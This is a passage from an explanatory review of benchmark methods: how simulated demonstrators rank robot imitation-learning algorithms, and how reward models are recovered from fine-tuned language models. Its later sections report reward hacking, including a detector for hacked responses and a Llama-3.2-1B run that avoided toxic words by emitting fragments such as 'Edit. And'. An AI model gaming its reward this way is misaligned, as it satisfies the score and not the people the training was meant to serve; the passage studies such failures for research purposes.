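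BCQ was the best of the three with the trained agents' data on Can and the worst with people's. But the agents' data also differed from the human data in quality and quantity. Mandlekar and colleagues saved the agent at 13 points during its training and recorded 300 attempts from each version. Most of these versions never succeeded, so this data was much worse than a typical benchmark's near-optimal demonstrations. It also contained 585,000 steps, about 25 times as many as the proficient operator's data.

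In another of their datasets, one person recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions: a success and a deliberate failure in which the arm threw the can away. Trained on this data, BCQ succeeded 44.7 percent of the time, compared with 64.0 percent for cloning without memory. Including failures in the data is therefore not enough to give BCQ an advantage, but the amount of data could still be part of the reason.

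The comparison may also understate the difficulty of moving from machine to human data, because Mandlekar and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each type of data. The part of BCQ that makes small adjustments to the chosen action usually improved performance with machine data but drastically reduced it with human data. A researcher who tuned BCQ only on machine data would probably have kept that part.

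### Choosing which version of a learner to use

A learner's success rate can change a lot during training, so the choice of saved version matters. In supervised learning, researchers usually choose the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. Mandlekar and colleagues compared this with testing every version on the task and keeping the most successful. The version with the lowest loss had a success rate 10 to 100 percent below the best version's. The final version also did much worse than the best one.

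Luck could explain the smaller drops, but not those close to 100 percent. Most learners had 40 saved versions, and each version's score came from 50 attempts. If every version truly succeeded 70 percent of the time, the best score out of 40 would be about 83 percent on average. A version chosen without looking at the scores would seem 16 percent worse than the top-scoring one, although all were equally good.

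Testing every version is usually impractical on a real robot. On theirs, Mandlekar and colleagues tested the final version 30 times on each task. It succeeded 96.7 percent of the time on the lifting task, 73.3 percent on Can and 3.3 percent on Tool Hang. In simulation, the best versions of the same type of learner succeeded 100, 98 and 67 percent of the time. Using the final version rather than the best one may account for some of this difference, along with everything else that changes on a real robot.

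An algorithm that looks best when experimenters can select versions by task success may not be best for someone who has only human recordings and no simulator.

### Whether the ranking stays the same

A simulated demonstrator doesn't have to produce the same scores as a person to be useful for choosing an algorithm. It has to put the algorithms in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

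ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the order is the same, and −1 means that it is reversed. These are the ranks for Can:

| Learner | Rank with trained agents | Rank with proficient operator | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no memory | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cloning, memory | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BCQ | 1 | 3 | −2 |

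The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. On this evidence, the trained agents were a poor substitute for the operator. If the three learners had instead scored 20, 30 and 10 percent with the agents' data, ρ would have been 1, even though each score would have been at least 70 points lower than with the operator's data.

Three algorithms are too few to establish much, because two random orders of three match exactly one time in six. The two cloning methods were also only 4 points apart with the agents' data, and their scores varied by about 3 points between training runs. If they had swapped places in that ranking, ρ would have been −1.

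Using all six algorithms from the study gives a clearer picture. The other three are two methods that set themselves intermediate goals and CQL, a second offline reinforcement-learning method. Their success rates on Can give these correlations:

| Datasets compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| Trained agents and proficient operator | 0.09 |
| Trained agents and six people | 0.26 |
| Trained agents and the person who recorded successes and failures | −0.03 |
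| Proficient operator and six people | 0.94 |
| Proficient operator and the person who recorded successes and failures | 0.94 |
| Two least experienced people and two most experienced | 1.00 |

The algorithms rank similarly across the human datasets but differently on the machine data. In the last row, cloning without memory scored 56.7 percent with data from the least experienced people and 83.3 percent with data from the most experienced, but the six algorithms ranked in the same order on both. For ranking these algorithms on this task, inexperienced people were a much better substitute for experienced ones than the trained agents were.

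The correlation depends on which algorithms are compared. CQL came last with every dataset, which makes the datasets seem to agree more. Without CQL, the correlation in the first row falls from 0.09 to −0.67. A benchmark can therefore look more valid than it is if it includes an algorithm that fails on every dataset.

For someone who needs only one algorithm, a more useful measure is how far the algorithm that does best on trained agents' data falls below the best algorithm on human data. On Can, BCQ did best with the trained agents' data. It was 11 percentage points below the best algorithm on the proficient operator's data and 37 points below the best on the six people's data.

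### Current methods and better stand-ins

The two 2021 studies tested recurrent networks, early offline reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation, so their exact rankings may not apply to newer methods. The 2026 comparison of scripted and human robot demonstrators gives some support to their broader conclusion, because it found that the best setting for a diffusion policy depended on the demonstrator.

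Mandlekar and colleagues recommended testing new offline reinforcement-learning methods on human data. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) tests a newer method this way on 900 of robomimic's mixed-skill demonstrations from three tasks. Such a test can show how well a method learns from people, but not whether methods would rank the same on data from trained agents. Checking that requires both kinds of data for the same task, preferably with similar success rates and the same number of demonstrations.

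An experimenter could then try to make the simulated demonstrator more like a human by adding pauses, slowly drifting errors or several different policies until the ranking of learning methods matches the ranking from human demonstrations. After enough adjustments, the rankings on one task could match by chance, so the experimenter would need to check the final demonstrator on a task that wasn't used to adjust it.

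## Language models trained on a known reward

Developers usually fine-tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's judgements of responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review this process in terms of inverse reinforcement learning and stress that developers have to build the reward model from human data.

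To test a learner on a known demonstrator, an experimenter can choose a reward model, fine-tune a language model against it, and use the fine-tuned model's responses as demonstrations. The learner then tries to recover the reward model's scores from those responses. As in the previous section, the demonstrator is a trained agent, but here the aim is to find out what trained language models pursue, so it doesn't stand in for a person.

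There are two ways to describe the task as a decision process. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, describe it token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat the whole response as a single action:

| | Token by token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt |
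| Action | The next token | The complete response |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token | The model's probabilities for whole responses |
| What happens next | The token joins the text | The episode ends |

Either way, the environment has no randomness and the learner knows exactly how it works.

### Inferring a reward from what training changed

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the learner responses from the language model both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the best policy is

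π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax formula with 1/λ in place of β, except that it starts from the original model's habits instead of from equal probabilities.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt politely 20 percent of the time and rudely 80 percent of the time. The polite answer's reward is 1 higher, and λ is 0.5. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the polite answer by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its probability to 65 percent. A learner given λ and the trained model, but not the original, would estimate the reward difference at 0.31. Comparing the two models gives the correct value of 1.

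Counting doesn't work for long responses, because the same response rarely appears twice. Beigi and colleagues instead train a neural network on sets of five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original. The network gives each response a score, and a softmax over the scores gives the probability that each one came from the trained model. In the example, if a set contains one polite and one rude answer, the odds that the polite one came from the trained model are (0.65/0.20) / (0.35/0.80), which is again about 7.4. Z(x) and the original model's probabilities cancel out, so the learner doesn't need to calculate them.

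With ideal data, the scores equal R/λ plus an unknown constant for each prompt. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt therefore gives their difference in reward, in units of λ, but the scores can't be used to compare rewards across prompts.

### Agreement with five reward models

The original model was Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Beigi and colleagues used five known reward models and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. By default, the learner had 50,000 contrasting pairs and a network of 98 million parameters. These are the averages for each reward model:

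| Reward model | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

Pairwise accuracy is how often the true and recovered rewards give the same response in a pair the higher score. The last column is the share of responses in one reward's top tenth that are also in the other's. The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 for all five reward models, but only Ultra-RM's Spearman correlation is that high.

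The paper doesn't specify which responses it scored, which makes its results harder to interpret. Training raises the reward, so the trained model's responses tend to score higher than the original model's. If the test mixed responses from both models, a network that only recognised the trained model's style would also get a positive correlation. The 91 percent overlap in the top tenth is also surprisingly high. If both rewards followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.89 would give an overlap of about 67 percent.

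The learner needed a lot of data. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and 0.89 with 50,000. Results were similar when Beigi and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B.

They also fine-tuned the original model again, using the recovered reward, and compared the result with the demonstrator. GPT-4 judged which of the two gave better responses:

| Model | Average true reward | KL divergence from the demonstrator | Wins against the demonstrator |
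|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15 | 0.046 | 18.2% |
| Supervised imitation | 3.78 | 0.044 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
| Demonstrator | 4.55 | 0 | 50% |

The model trained on the recovered reward achieved 94 percent of the demonstrator's gain in true reward, but this training removed only about half of the original model's KL divergence from the demonstrator. Some of the remaining divergence could be due to chance, since two training runs on the same reward don't produce exactly the same policy. Training a second model on the true reward would show how much divergence chance alone produces.

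Direct preference optimisation trains the language model to favour the demonstrator's responses over the original model's, without a separate reward model. It did slightly better than training on the recovered reward, so success on this test doesn't require an explicit reward. A harder test would be to train a different language model on the recovered reward, or to apply that reward to unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

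### Checking for reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. In one experiment, Beigi and colleagues make this measurable by training a model on a flawed reward and using a second reward to define true quality.

The detector splits the recovered reward into many small features and compares each feature's activity on known hacked responses with its usual activity. It flags the features that contribute an unusually large amount to the hacked responses' scores. In the experiment with two rewards, the flagged features distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for the flawed reward's score. Retraining with a penalty on these features raised the true reward from 3.52 to 4.38.

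The experimenters know both rewards, so they can check the improvement in true quality, but they can't check whether the detector flagged the right features because nobody planted a specific flaw. The detector also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking to start with. The experiment therefore tests whether the detector can recognise more cases of a known problem, not whether it can discover a new one.

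### Smaller models and toxic language

Joselowitz and colleagues ran an earlier test on two Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The known reward was a toxicity classifier that gave higher scores to less toxic text. The learner had to give the fine-tuned model's responses higher scores than the original model's more toxic ones.

The test set for the recovered rewards was 500 online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, half of them labelled toxic by people. The main text reports accuracies of 84 percent for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger one, but the error rates in an appendix imply about 75 and 85 percent.

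These accuracies compare the recovered reward with human labels, not with the training reward. For the larger model, the appendix shows that the recovered and training rewards agreed on 72 percent of comments. That is modest, because a failed learner that labeled every comment non-toxic agreed with the training reward on 64 percent. The appendix also implies that the training reward matched the human labels only about 83 percent of the time, so a perfect copy of it would have scored slightly lower on those labels than the recovered reward did.

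Much of the disagreement seems to come from where each reward separates toxic from non-toxic comments. The figures imply that the recovered reward classified about 303 of the 500 comments as toxic, the training reward classified about 179 as toxic, and about 171 were toxic under both. Comparisons between pairs of responses don't determine this dividing point, since adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. A rank correlation with the training reward would have been a fairer test.

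Human labels and the training reward are therefore different standards. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests comparing learned rewards with a third standard, cognitive models of how people infer each other's goals.

The learner failed when fine-tuning had hardly changed the demonstrator. In one such case, the learner classified every comment as non-toxic. Training the 70-million-parameter model on a reward from a failed run raised the share of toxic responses from 12 to 17 percent, while a reward from a successful run lowered it to 6 percent.

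Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, used 20,000 pairs of responses for each of four models with 135 to 410 million parameters. Their method puts extra weight on pairs that the learner gets wrong or scores almost equally. It can identify these pairs from its own scores or use toxicity labels. These are some of the results for Pythia-410M:

| Learner | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
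|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight, using its own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight, using labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

The distance is a simplified version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. The learner with the best AUC was further from the true reward than the standard learner, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. The closest was the learner that also had toxicity labels. If the scores were normally distributed, the distances would correspond to correlations of about 0.75 for the standard learner, 0.66 for the one with the best AUC and 0.80 for the one with toxicity labels.

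Patel and colleagues also retrained a 360-million-parameter model. About 6 percent of its responses were toxic after training on their recovered reward, compared with 9 percent for a standard recovered reward and 4 percent for the true reward.

Bou and colleagues used a Bayesian learner and models with up to 8 billion parameters. The rewards they recovered scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's in 75 to 77 percent of pairs for toxicity and about 73 percent for helpfulness. An accurate reward would do so in fewer than 100 percent of pairs, because the original model sometimes gives the better response by chance.

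### The reward in training and the reward behind the behaviour

The experimenter knows exactly what reward a language model was fine-tuned to maximise, but the model, unlike an optimal gridworld demonstrator, may not maximise it.

In the example with polite and rude answers, suppose training stops when the polite answer has reached 40 percent instead of 65. Comparing the two models then gives the polite answer an advantage of 0.49 instead of 1. This is a wrong estimate of the training reward but a correct description of the trained model's behaviour.

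In a small experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues trained Pythia-70M to complete sentences with a non-toxic adjective. The reward was about +0.5 for any adjective on the non-toxic list, about −0.5 for a toxic one, and about −0.3 if both kinds appeared. Before training, the model's outputs included 217 non-toxic adjectives, 50 of them distinct. Afterwards they included 499, but only 31 distinct ones. The model came to favour some non-toxic adjectives even though the reward did not consistently favour any of them over the others. The sampling method, which leaves out the least likely words, may explain part of this. A reward that described the model's behaviour accurately would have to include that preference.

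The trained model also produced no toxic adjectives, so one can't infer from its outputs that using both kinds of adjective was slightly less bad than using only a toxic one.

There is always some reward that describes the behaviour perfectly. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

R(x, y) = λ log [π_E(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Any trained model is optimal for this reward, however badly its training went, as long as it gives no response that the original model couldn't give. Beigi and colleagues accept this limitation, saying that their method needs a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

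But they then score the method by its correlation with the training reward. A correlation of 0.81, as with ArmoRM-8B, could mean that the learner made mistakes or that the demonstrator didn't fully maximise its reward. An experimenter with access to both models could separate these causes, because the models' token probabilities give the probability of any response. Comparing the recovered reward with the log-ratio in the formula would test the learner, and comparing the log-ratio with the training reward would show how closely the demonstrator followed that reward.

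The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict a language model's responses needs the reward that describes its behaviour, even if nobody intended that reward. But finding flaws in a reward model requires the training reward, including the parts that the language model hasn't yet learned to exploit.

### What a high correlation can miss

A recovered reward can match the true one on nearly all responses and still be dangerous to train on. Suppose an experimenter scores 10,000 responses. The recovered reward ranks 9,990 of them in the right order, but it puts the ten worst responses at the top. The scores would be:

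| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.994 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 99.8% |
| Top-10% overlap | 99% |

The error barely changes even the measure computed only on the top tenth, because ten responses are only 1 percent of that group. But training on the recovered reward would make these responses more common. If they make up 0.1 percent of the original model's output and the recovered reward scores them 10λ above all the others, ideal training would raise their share to 96 percent.

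Bou and colleagues had a similar result. Their learner processed the data in five rounds, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the reward recovered in each round. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And" that the original model would rarely write. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent responses. Accuracy on ordinary pairs may not have helped much in detecting the hacking, since in a separate comparison it was 76 percent for learning in one round and 75 percent for learning in five.

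Training a model on the recovered reward is therefore a useful check, and Beigi and colleagues' reward passed it. But they used the same training settings as for the demonstrator, so the result doesn't show what would happen with longer training or a weaker penalty.

A learner can also estimate its own uncertainty and use it to flag unusual responses. Bou and colleagues' learner was more uncertain about responses further from its training data, with a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance. But their reward is a weighted sum of features with a separate uncertainty for each weight, so unusually large feature values make the total more uncertain. The correlation therefore largely follows from the model's design, and it doesn't show that the learner makes its largest errors where it is most uncertain.
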